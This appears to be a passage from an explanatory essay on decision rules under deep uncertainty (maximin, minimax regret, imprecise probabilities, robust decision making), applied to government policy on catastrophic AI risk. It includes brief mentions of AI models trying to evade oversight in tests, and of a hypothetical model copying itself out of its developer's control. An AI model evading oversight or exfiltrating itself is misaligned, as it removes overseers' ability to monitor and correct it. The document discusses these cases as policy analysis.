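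Minimax regret counts the third future fully as soon as somebody adds it to the list, however unlikely it is. Under expected value, its effect would depend on its probability. At 0.1%, it would raise the probability of the dangerous future needed to justify preparation only from about 3.2% to 3.4%. A defender of precautions could respond to the third future by adding a fourth in which doing nothing has a regret of 90, which would make doing nothing the worst choice again. Although minimax regret uses no probabilities, its result still depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as with Alexander's 50% rule.

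Maximin's ranking also changes with the list, though less so here. The worst payoffs become 0, 5 and 5, so maximin no longer ranks restriction above preparation.

Minimax regret also depends on the list of options. If someone proposes a complete ban on AI, which yields 0 in the benign future and 100 in the dangerous one, the largest regrets across the two original futures are 100 for doing nothing, 40 for preparation, 30 for restriction and 100 for the ban. Under this rule, the government should now choose restriction instead of preparation, even though it would still reject the ban. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a condition called contraction consistency, which requires that an acceptable option stay acceptable when other options are removed. Minimax regret violates this condition, since restriction stops being acceptable once the ban is removed.

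### Rules that use a range of probabilities

A government that has no single probability may still have a range. Suppose that the evidence allows any probability of the dangerous future from 0.1% to 20%. Because expected value changes in a straight line with the probability, the two ends are enough to show how each option does:

| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|
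| Do nothing | 99.9 | 80.0 |
| Modest preparation | 98.0 | 90.4 |
| Strict restriction | 70.0 | 72.0 |

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended *maximin over a set of probabilities*, also known as Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). The rule is to find each option's lowest expected value across the probabilities in the set P, and choose the option for which this value is highest. In symbols, one maximises min over p in P of EVₚ(a), where EVₚ(a) is the expected value of option a under probability p. The lowest values are 80 for doing nothing, 90.4 for preparation and 70 for restriction, so the rule favours preparation.

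This rule is less extreme than ordinary maximin because it takes some account of how unlikely the worst outcome is. But if the range ran from 0% to 100%, the two rules would agree, and the government would choose restriction. It would also choose restriction for any range that began near zero and reached about 74%. So if the government counted every expert's estimate, including Yampolskiy's 99%, it would reach the strong conclusion. The modest conclusion therefore requires a reason to leave out the highest estimates.

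Part of the rule's appeal comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. Γ-maximin fits both because it compares the lowest possible chance of winning each bet. That chance is one third for red and zero for black, and it is two thirds for "black or yellow" and one third for "red or yellow".

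People may have other reasons for these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions Al-Najjar and Weinstein's suggestion that people suspect whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Even without that explanation, a common preference isn't necessarily reasonable.

Someone may also have a best guess but not fully trust it. One proposal is to score each option by a weighted average of its expected value under the best guess and its lowest expected value in the range, with more weight on the best guess the more one trusts it. Suppose the government's best guess is 1%, which makes doing nothing slightly better than preparing (99 against 97.6). Under this rule, it should still prepare unless it gives that guess a weight of more than about 88%.

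*Maximality* is more permissive. An option beats another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set, and any option that nothing else beats is permissible. In symbols, option a is permissible unless some option b has EVₚ(b) > EVₚ(a) for every p in P. Preparation beats restriction throughout the range, which rules out restriction. Doing nothing is better than preparation at 0.1% and worse at 20%, so neither beats the other and the government may choose either.

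The difference between Γ-maximin and maximality matches the two readings of "nobody can rule out a catastrophe". If only some of the allowed probabilities are high enough to justify preparation, Γ-maximin can still require it, but maximality only permits it. Maximality requires preparation only if the whole range lies above 3.2%. A critic who accepts the range of 0.1% to 20% and follows maximality can therefore reasonably refuse to spend anything.

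*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares these two rules with a third, *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed. E-admissibility permits an option only if it is the best of all the options under at least one probability in the set. All three rules reject an option that another beats under every probability, and all three agree with expected value when there is only one probability. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) also compares the three rules and illustrates their differences with a numerical example.

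E-admissibility and maximality can give different answers when a government faces two camps of experts. Suppose one camp puts the probability of the dangerous future at 1%, the other puts it at 70%, and the government considers only these two numbers. The optimists rank doing nothing first, preparation second and restriction last, and the pessimists rank them in reverse. E-admissibility rules out preparation because neither camp ranks it first. Maximality permits it because neither of the other options is better according to both camps. If the government also considered the probabilities in between, preparation would be the best option for many of them, and both rules would permit it. A compromise between the camps therefore requires either maximality or a reason to consider the intermediate probabilities.

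Permissive rules can leave more than one option, so some philosophers add a second stage to choose among them. Levi's procedure starts with E-admissibility, then has a step for keeping options open, and finally applies maximin to the options that remain. With the range of 0.1% to 20%, E-admissibility leaves two options, doing nothing and preparing. Their worst payoffs are 0 and 60 respectively, so under maximin the government should prepare.

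Stewart explores this kind of order because of a conflict between precaution and trade-offs. A principle that forbids any option sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe contradicts the claim that, in at least one such case, the benefits make the more dangerous option acceptable. Stewart proves that allowing imprecise probabilities, or values that people cannot compare, does not remove the contradiction. The proof is less damaging to precaution than it may sound, since a strict prohibition obviously cannot have exceptions, but it gives a reason to weigh costs and benefits first and use precaution only to choose among the options that remain. In the example, maximin leads to restriction if applied first and to preparation if applied last.

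### When maximin is reasonable

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, defends maximin for a limited class of decisions, using conditions that he draws from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditions are that:

1. knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
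3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits these conditions. He also thinks that disputes over precautions against climate change are really about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, and disputes over precautions against AI risk are largely about the same thing.

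Experts' failure to agree on a probability is good support for Condition 1. The condition fits less well when a government can defend a range, because a range of 0.1% to 20% is already some knowledge of the likelihoods, and maximin ignores it.

Condition 2 is the hardest for strict restriction to meet. Restriction guarantees 70 points but gives up as many as 30 in the benign future, and many people would care a great deal about the medical and scientific advances those points represent. Stewart uses AI as an example of this difficulty, asking whether slower research would help avert extinction or delay a better life for millions of people. Aldred has suggested reading the condition as holding when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who regards extinction this way could accept the condition, but would also have to reject the payoff table, because it puts extinction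 and medical advances on the same scale.

Condition 3 clearly applies to doing nothing if its payoff of 0 means extinction. Whether it applies to preparation depends on what the payoff of 60 represents. If 60 means a crisis that people survive, there is no special reason to let maximin override the other rules and reject preparation. If 60 is an average over success and failure, preparation can also end in extinction. But so can restriction, for instance if another country ignores it, and maximin cannot rank options that have the same worst outcome.

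Condition 4 is meant to exclude fanciful disasters such as an alien invasion. Hopster points out that without probabilities, it is unclear what makes an outcome realistic. Resnik, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and analogy with known cases. Loss of control is more plausible than an alien invasion by these criteria, because researchers have seen AI models try to evade oversight in tests, though it has no precedent on a catastrophic scale. Calling a threat realistic also seems to involve a rough judgment that it is not too improbable. This doesn't contradict condition 1, since one can believe that a probability is above some low level without knowing what it is, but it means that maximin still requires judging likelihoods.

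The conditions fit better if the choice is only between preparation and doing nothing. Preparation then guarantees 60 points, gives up just 2 in the benign future and avoids the worst outcome in the table. So Gardiner's defence of maximin supports the modest conclusion better than the strong one, even though maximin favours restriction when all three options are available. (*There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that any one principle captures what people mean by precaution, and looks instead to the various practices that sailors use to navigate safely.)

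A rule can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a dislike of risk gives precaution a better foundation than a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone can dislike risk even when the probabilities are known. One way to model this is to weight the improvement from an option's worst outcome to its best by less than the probability of getting it. If the government squares that probability, doing nothing is worth 100(1 − *p*)² and preparation is worth 60 + 38(1 − *p*)². Preparation is then the better choice when *p* is above about 1.6%, half the usual threshold. Squaring is only an example, and a stronger or weaker dislike of risk would give a different threshold.

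### Whether rational belief must be precise

Rules for choosing with a range of probabilities are of no use if a rational person must always have a single probability. The philosopher Adam Elga argues for this view, but he also supplied one of the best examples against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems more precise than the evidence supports. Weirich adds in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for missing information.

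Defenders of imprecise probabilities also distinguish being undecided from being indifferent. If one of two options improves slightly, a person who was indifferent between them will choose it, but a person who was undecided may still be undecided. The government is undecided in this sense. If preparation lowered the outcome in the benign future by 1 point instead of 2, the probability at which it becomes worthwhile would fall from 3.2% to 1.6%. That is still inside the range of 0.1% to 20%, so under maximality the government could still choose either option. The loss would have to fall to about 0.06 points before preparation was better at every probability in the range.

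A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* would rather try a single probability first and add a note on how likely it is to change and by how much. The note shows other people how fragile the estimate is and helps in deciding whether to gather more evidence. But if the government has to decide today and does so by expected value, it will still use the single number.

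The choice often depends less on the exact ends of a range than it would on a single probability, which partly answers the objection that the ends are arbitrary. Someone who cannot justify 3% may be no better able to justify 0.1% and 20%, but with the payoffs in the table, maximality gives the same answer for any range with a lower end below 3.2% and an upper end between 3.2% and 58%. The objection does apply when the lower end is close to 3.2%, because moving it from 3% to 3.5% changes preparation from optional to required. A person with a single probability close to the threshold faces a similar problem, but for that person the two options are almost equally good, so a mistake makes little difference.

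A range of probabilities can also be too wide to learn from. Someone who refuses to rule out any probability has a range from 0% to 100%, and no ordinary evidence can narrow it, because a probability that starts at 0% or 100% never changes. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. The statistician Peter Walley replied that such a range is a trivial model of complete ignorance, and that a slightly narrower one can lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard holds that complete ignorance of this kind is never a legitimate state of belief.

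A less extreme range can still respond slowly to evidence. Suppose researchers discover something ten times as likely in the dangerous future as in the benign one. The range of 0.1% to 20% then becomes about 1% to 71%. Maximality still permits doing nothing, because 1% is below the threshold of 3.2%. The evidence would have to be more than 33 times as likely in the dangerous future to rule out doing nothing. If the range had started at zero, no amount of such evidence would rule it out.

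Evidence can turn a precise probability into a range, which philosophers call *dilation*. In an example by Roger White, someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. The coin lands with the statement facing up, so it has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads was 50% before the toss, but now it ranges from 0% to 100%. White finds it absurd that such apparently irrelevant information should have this effect. The usual reply is that the information is relevant, but its implications depend on a statement you know nothing about. Bradley, in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty, defends imprecise probabilities against this objection and also criticises several standard arguments for precision.

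Elga's main objection is that imprecise probabilities lead to bad choices over time. In a version of his example, someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin whose bias you don't know. Bet A loses $10 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the probability of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$10 and $15. Maximality permits you to refuse each bet separately, and Γ-maximin requires it, so you could end up with nothing.

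A government that follows maximality can also end up with a certain loss. Suppose preparation costs 1 point this year and 1 point next year, and works only if the government completes it. Maximality permits the government to start. A year later it permits the government to stop, since stopping is better than finishing at 0.1% and worse at 20%. But a government that starts and then stops has wasted a point, so it is worse off than if it had never started, at every probability in the range. A government that maximized expected value using one fixed probability would not do this.

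Elga concluded that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler and, separately, Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that some rules do forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Chandler also argues that Elga's standard is too strict and that at least one kind of imprecise model meets a slightly weaker one. Bradley and Steele reply that a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets, and they find that the rule the others propose gives strange results in other cases.

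A practical remedy is to judge whole plans instead of single steps. Whatever the probability, taking both bets is better than refusing both, and never starting preparation is better than starting and giving up. Maximality therefore rules out both mistakes when the person compares complete plans in advance. This works only if people stick to their plans, which is harder for governments than for individuals because the officials who start a programme are often not the ones who have to finish it.

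## Robustness across many possible futures

Rules such as maximin and minimax regret start from a finished list of options and futures. In practice, much of the difficulty is in drawing up that list, and a government that leaves something out can apply a sensible rule and still make a bad decision. Analysts who work on deep uncertainty therefore put much of their effort into this earlier step. They look for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures even if it is the best in none.

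Better security for hospital computers is robust in this sense. It is less clear how many of the proposed measures against catastrophic AI risk are robust, or whether the robust ones would be enough.

### How Robust Decision Making works

The best-known method for finding such policies is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed around 2000. It grew out of an argument at RAND in 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged the people who ran RAND's combat simulations to forecast the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the forecasts. Lempert answers that analysts can use an unreliable model to find out which plans fail and under what conditions.

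An analysis has five steps, and the people involved usually go through them more than once:

1. They list their goals, the policies open to them and the things they are unsure about, and settle on a model that connects these.
2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy misses its goals. For a city's water plan, the answer might be "when demand grows by more than 3% a year and rainfall drops by a tenth".
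4. They compare what each policy gains and gives up under those conditions.
5. They revise the policies to repair the weaknesses and test them again. The revised policies often specify what to do now, which signs to watch for and what to do if the signs appear.

Prediction-based planning starts by estimating how likely different futures are, so it can stall when the parties disagree about those estimates. Opponents of a policy can also block it by casting doubt on its forecast. People who disagree about the chance of a severe drought may still agree that a plan is poor if even a mild drought would ruin it.

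### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000). A government that wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions can tax carbon, subsidise cleaner energy technology or do both. Standard economics favours the tax. A subsidy might still help if a new technology becomes cheaper as more people use it, or if people learn about it mainly from others who have tried it, but nobody knew how strong these effects would be.

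Robalino and Lempert built a model in which many simulated producers choose among energy technologies, and each choice affects what the others later learn and pay. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and for some the research literature gave only a range. There were far too many combinations of inputs to run them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 that differed from one another as much as possible while still reproducing the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Even so, their projected emissions for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten.

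The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than a subsidy alone, so the rest of the analysis compared these two. Of the five inputs that mattered most, four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone had lower regret when the obstacles and the damage were both small, and the combination usually had lower regret otherwise. The combination was only slightly worse than the tax in futures that favored the tax, but the tax was much worse in the others. Finally, Robalino and Lempert had the algorithm search for futures that contradicted their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

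Robalino and Lempert brought probabilities back at the end, when they mapped how the better policy depended on the likelihood of severe climate damage and the likelihood that the economy departs from the textbook model. The combined policy was better whenever both probabilities were moderate or large. The study still needed probabilities, but it reduced 30 uncertainties to two and showed that rough estimates of those two were enough.

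But all 1,611 futures came from the same model, so searching through its inputs would not have revealed anything important that the model left out. It is also hard to check whether the method leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet observe the long-run results of policies that governments chose this way. Existing evaluations cover how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

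### Robust satisficing

Lempert and his colleagues often only lay out the trade-offs, but they have also recommended a rule for choosing, *robust satisficing*, which means preferring the option that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. ("Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on something satisfactory instead of searching for the best.) The possibilities can be futures or all the probabilities that the evidence allows. In the second case, if P is the set of allowed probabilities, option a gets the score μ(Sₐ), where Sₐ is the part of P on which the expected value of a is satisfactory and μ measures the size of that part.

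A policy that looks best on a government's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities in the set that the evidence allows. The case for the rule begins with an objection to the usual rules for imprecise probabilities, which Mogensen and Thorstad think depend too heavily on one or two members of that set. Maximality permits an option that comes out ahead on a single probability, however badly it does on the rest, and Γ-maximin looks only at each option's worst expected value. Neither rule favours an option for doing well on the moderate probabilities in between.

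In the government's choice, the expected value is 100 − 100*p* for doing nothing, 98 − 38*p* for modest preparation and 70 + 10*p* for strict restriction, where *p* ranges from 0.1% to 20%. If the government regards an expected value of 90 as good enough, robust satisficing favours preparation, which reaches 90 at every probability in the range. Doing nothing reaches it only when *p* is at most 10%, which is about half the range, and restriction never does.

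The result depends on where the government sets the bar. Preparation ranks first if the bar is between 80 and about 96.8. Below 80, doing nothing also passes in every future, so the rule ranks the two equally. Above that range, doing nothing ranks first. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on where to set the bar and assume that decision-makers must decide for themselves.

### Whether counting brings probabilities back

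The rule also needs a way to measure how wide a range is. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such measure brings back the probabilities that supporters of the method wanted to avoid.

A simple numerical example reproduces the worry. Suppose the government considers every probability from 0.1% to 100%, sets the bar at 75 and has only two options, doing nothing and restriction. Doing nothing meets the bar at probabilities up to 25%, and restriction meets it from 50% upwards. On an ordinary scale, restriction passes on about half the range and doing nothing on a quarter. But a government might reasonably think in factors of ten, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. On that scale, doing nothing passes on 80% of the range and restriction on only 10%, so the ranking reverses even though the evidence and the policies are the same.

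Choosing a scale means giving some probabilities more weight than others, which looks a lot like judging how likely each one is to be correct. The statistician Leonard Savage's reasoning implies that someone who thinks every probability from 0.1% to 20% is equally likely to be correct should use the average, about 10%. Anyone who could justify that precise probability would not need a special rule for deep uncertainty.

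Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a way to avoid this problem. Weights over a set of probabilities are themselves probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, deny that any member has to be correct. They hold that an opinion should be as incomplete as the evidence for it, so the right response to incomplete evidence is the whole range, with no single true number in it. On this view, the size of a part of the range is not the chance that the correct probability lies there. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also note that Lempert and others in the field often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a correct one.

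The reply does not help with counts of futures, which most of these studies use. Only one future will happen, so a government that prefers a policy because it succeeds in 1,200 of 1,611 futures is acting as though all of them were equally likely. When Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972, they noted that using it amounts to giving every future the same probability and scoring an acceptable result as 1 and any other as 0. Equal weights would be especially hard to defend in the carbon study, because its algorithm chose futures for their variety.

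In some cases, policies can be compared without counting the futures in which each succeeds. With the range of 0.1% to 20% and a bar of 90, preparation passes at every probability where doing nothing passes and at some others, so it comes out ahead on any scale. The same is true in a simulation when one policy succeeds in every future where its rival does and in some others. A defender of a cheap precaution can often argue this way, because the cost is too small to push the result below the bar in futures where the precaution proves unnecessary. Someone who says only that a policy succeeds in *most* futures is relying on a judgment about likelihood, even if they don't acknowledge it.

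### Why settle for good enough

A sceptic could accept the idea of robustness and still ask why an option should only have to be good enough. In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed a robustness rule that instead chooses the option that is *best* on the largest share of the allowed probabilities. Simon's case for accepting a good-enough option was about people who examine options one at a time and save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. That reason does not apply to a government comparing finished policies side by side, because it has already done the searching.

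Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory. If we treat each allowed probability as a voter, Starr's rule works like an ordinary election in which everyone names one favourite. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. The mixture wins an ordinary election. But if there are two versions of the mixture, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters divide equally between them, each version gets 30% and the tax wins with 40%, although most voters still prefer a mixture. Under approval voting, people who accept one version would presumably accept the other, and the tax would lose.

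This matters because people can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. Under Starr's rule, an opponent could defeat a proposal for AI safety research by listing six kinds of such research as separate options.

Approval voting has this advantage only if the bar stays fixed when the list of options changes. Studies in Lempert's tradition usually count a policy as satisfactory if its regret is small, so a new option can change which of the old ones pass, as it can with minimax regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend using regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the problem of changing lists, and also argue that a fixed bar fits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of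 zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

They do not claim to have fully justified the rule. Approval voting is better than an ordinary election in this respect, but another voting method might be better than both, and several other methods do not need a bar.

### What researchers have done for AI

No full study of this kind seems to exist for AI policy. To do one, someone would have to model how AI develops and affects society, run candidate policies through many futures, find where they fail, and revise them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that testing what a government needs across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI".

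One obstacle is that a model of AI risk would be hard to test. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of inputs for which their model did not reproduce fifty years of economic history. There is no comparable history of people losing control of AI, so modellers could rule out far fewer assumptions, and many bad ones would remain. Several organisations could save money by sharing one model, but they would also share its mistakes.

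In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making as an alternative to plans that depend on disputed forecasts. AI companies have published policies that set out when a new capability triggers stricter safeguards, but these deal with one company and one type of hazard at a time. They would be of little use if, for example, a model copied itself out of its developer's control but did not go on to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry of such scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans saying what would make them act and what they would do, and officials would look for gaps and conflicts. The plans would be useful for a simulation, but collecting them would not show whether they would work.

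The closest thing to a robust analysis is the pilot study that Mengesha and colleagues released in August 2026. They start from governments' usual practice of ranking dangers by likelihood and impact and planning for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues would instead ask what a government needs to be able to do in many different crises.

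They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Within each kind they vary three features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for scenarios that cover all eight combinations. They also list 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. Raters then judge, for each capability in each scenario:

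- whether it applies at all;
- whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation;
- whether anything else could replace it;
- how effective it would be, and how much harm it would do to others.

The team had time to rate 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and then ranked them under five decision rules. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing serious harm, and another counts only existential scenarios in which nothing could replace the capability. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive interventions. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability. If a full study found the same pattern, a government could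 start work on coordination before deciding how cautious to be.

Mengesha and colleagues do not put much weight on the ranking. It rests on a small number of ratings, and all five rules require a capability to be effective and take its effectiveness from those same ratings, so they would tend to agree even if the ratings were wrong. The ranking also depends on which scenarios are on the list, which is the problem of counting again. Mengesha and colleagues accept that if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios, the choice of scenarios does so implicitly. In an American precedent they mention, 12 of the 15 scenarios used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward it.

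### Spreading research over easy and hard cases

A research funder can also be robust by backing different projects for different futures. The AI company Anthropic made this argument for its own research in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Making advanced AI safe might be easy, so that existing training methods are nearly enough and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. It might be hard but possible. Or it might be practically impossible, in which case the most useful research would produce evidence strong enough to persuade the world not to build such systems. Anthropic did not claim to know which was true and proposed a portfolio of research that would be useful in any of the three cases.

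Suppose a funder can choose between a technical project and a project that gathers evidence of danger. The technical project yields 10 points of benefit if safety is possible and nothing if it is not, and the evidence project does the reverse. Suppose also that if the funder splits the money, whichever project turns out to be useful still yields 7 points. Funding only the technical project then has a higher expected value than splitting only if the chance that safety is possible is above 70%, and funding only the evidence project does only if that chance is below 30%. A funder whose estimate falls between 30% and 70% should split the money and does not need a more precise number.

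If each half-funded project yielded only 5 points, however, splitting the money would at best tie for the highest expected value, and only at 50%. So the portfolio argument depends on either diminishing returns or a cautious rule such as maximin. Diminishing returns are plausible in a small field, where the first few researchers can take the most promising questions. The argument also applies only to dividing a research budget. If safety is practically impossible, building advanced AI would be a mistake, however well the builders had spread their research.

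### Policies that help whatever AI turns out to be

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, have their own version of the robustness argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that AI will be like electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but only over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, and people can stay in control without drastic measures. Others expect superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people and might escape human control.

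Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect evidence to resolve the whole disagreement. They also doubt that a compromise would work, because a policy that protects against one danger can make the other worse. As in their earlier essay, they favour policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their general strategy is resilience, which means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

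| Group | Examples | If AI is normal | If superintelligent AI is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger institutions | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government | Helps | Helps |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
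| Openness and competition | Open release of models, wide access to AI for defenders, several competing regulators | Helps | Might make control harder |

Research and monitoring are appealing partly because they can reduce the disagreement itself. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further evidence could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled this out. Research could also show that the danger is real, so people on both sides have reason to pay for it.

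Narayanan and Kapoor hope for general agreement on everything in the table except openness and competition. They recommend those policies too, but cautiously, and are ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

Openness and competition are not robust by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. They acknowledge that a policy that could help to unleash a superintelligent system is harmful if the assumption behind it is wrong. Readiness to change course also helps less here than usual, because nobody can recall a model after its developer has released it for anyone to download. Defending openness on the ground that superintelligent AI is unlikely would require the kind of judgment about likelihood that they tell governments not to rely on. However, they also argue that the alternative would make things worse in either future.

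### The dispute over nonproliferation

The alternative is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting the number of people and organisations that can obtain powerful AI. Governments might do this by imposing export controls, requiring licences to build or distribute models, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could restrict access to capable models for long, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and training them keeps getting cheaper. They also expect restrictions to increase the danger. If many services depend on a few models, attackers can exploit a single flaw in all of them, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies have the most capable models, only their employees can study those models closely for safety. And a government that relies on restricting access may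 neglect its other defences, so a single leak could do great damage. To guard against biological attack, they would rather control dangerous materials and equipment, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

So the dispute is only partly about how likely superintelligent AI is. Suppose that restricting access leaves society 4 points worse off if AI is normal, and 100 points better off if superintelligent AI is coming and the restriction works. At a 10% chance of superintelligent AI, the expected loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, and the expected gain is 10 points multiplied by the chance that the restriction works. That chance has to be above 36% for the restriction to be worthwhile. Two people could agree on the 10% and still disagree about the policy because they disagree about whether the restriction would work. If a failed restriction leaves society worse off than none, as Narayanan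 and Kapoor believe, the required chance is higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that replied to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that AI has affected the job market slowly, but he does not think its dangers are normal. AI models can gain abilities that their developers did not foresee, and he thinks this can justify government action to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the slow spread of technology does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool.

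They regard a government intervention as more extraordinary, and so in need of a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

- it responds to harms that people expect but have not yet seen;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to show how much effort such interventions can take. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium makes bombs easier to control. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They think that rivals can match the most capable models within months, so a government would need stricter and stricter controls to keep dangerous abilities out of reach. They would rather use the available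 time for defence, for example by helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, if governments and companies do it well, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Someone more worried about AI could support the same delay and the same spending on defence, but would still disagree with them about what to do when the delay ends.

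Resilience also has a practical weakness, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at this and has done little so far. One official can impose a restriction quickly, but a programme to protect hospitals achieves nothing without funding. A fair comparison would therefore test both kinds of policy in futures where governments carry them out badly.

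Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on grounds of legitimacy. Under the principle for justifying limits on freedom in *AI as Normal Technology*, requiring a licence to develop certain models would need a justification that reasonable people could not reject, but paying for research on defences would not. They think many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because its justification did not convince them. On this view, a licensing requirement could do well in every future and still be illegitimate. But people who fear that AI will kill them can also reasonably object to a policy that exposes them to the danger, and the principle does not explain why their objection should count for less.

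### Harmless measures may not be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a policy does harm when its assumptions fail. Robustness is a higher standard, because a robust policy must do acceptably well in each of a wide range of futures. If superintelligent AI is coming, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would do no harm and probably help, but they might be far from enough. If doing acceptably well means avoiding catastrophe, a package of harmless measures could meet the standard in the normal future and fail in the dangerous one. An analyst using Lempert's method would treat this as a weakness in the package and try to fix it.

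Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the dangerous future does not belong on the list. They consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually describe it, and they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Simulation cannot settle this, because the analyst has to decide which futures are plausible before simulating any of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor take the dangerous future seriously enough to advise caution about open models, so it is hard to see why they should ignore it when they judge whether their other measures are sufficient.

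The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a tentative idea of what might be missing. In its loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, meaning that a government lacking any one of them would fail. The team found only one type of capability that existential scenarios alone required, the ability to contain computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure behind them. These powers are close to the ones Narayanan and Kapoor are most reluctant to give a government. A government could obtain them more easily if a legislature granted them in advance, with limits on their use, than if officials had to claim them in an emergency.

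## The value of keeping later choices open

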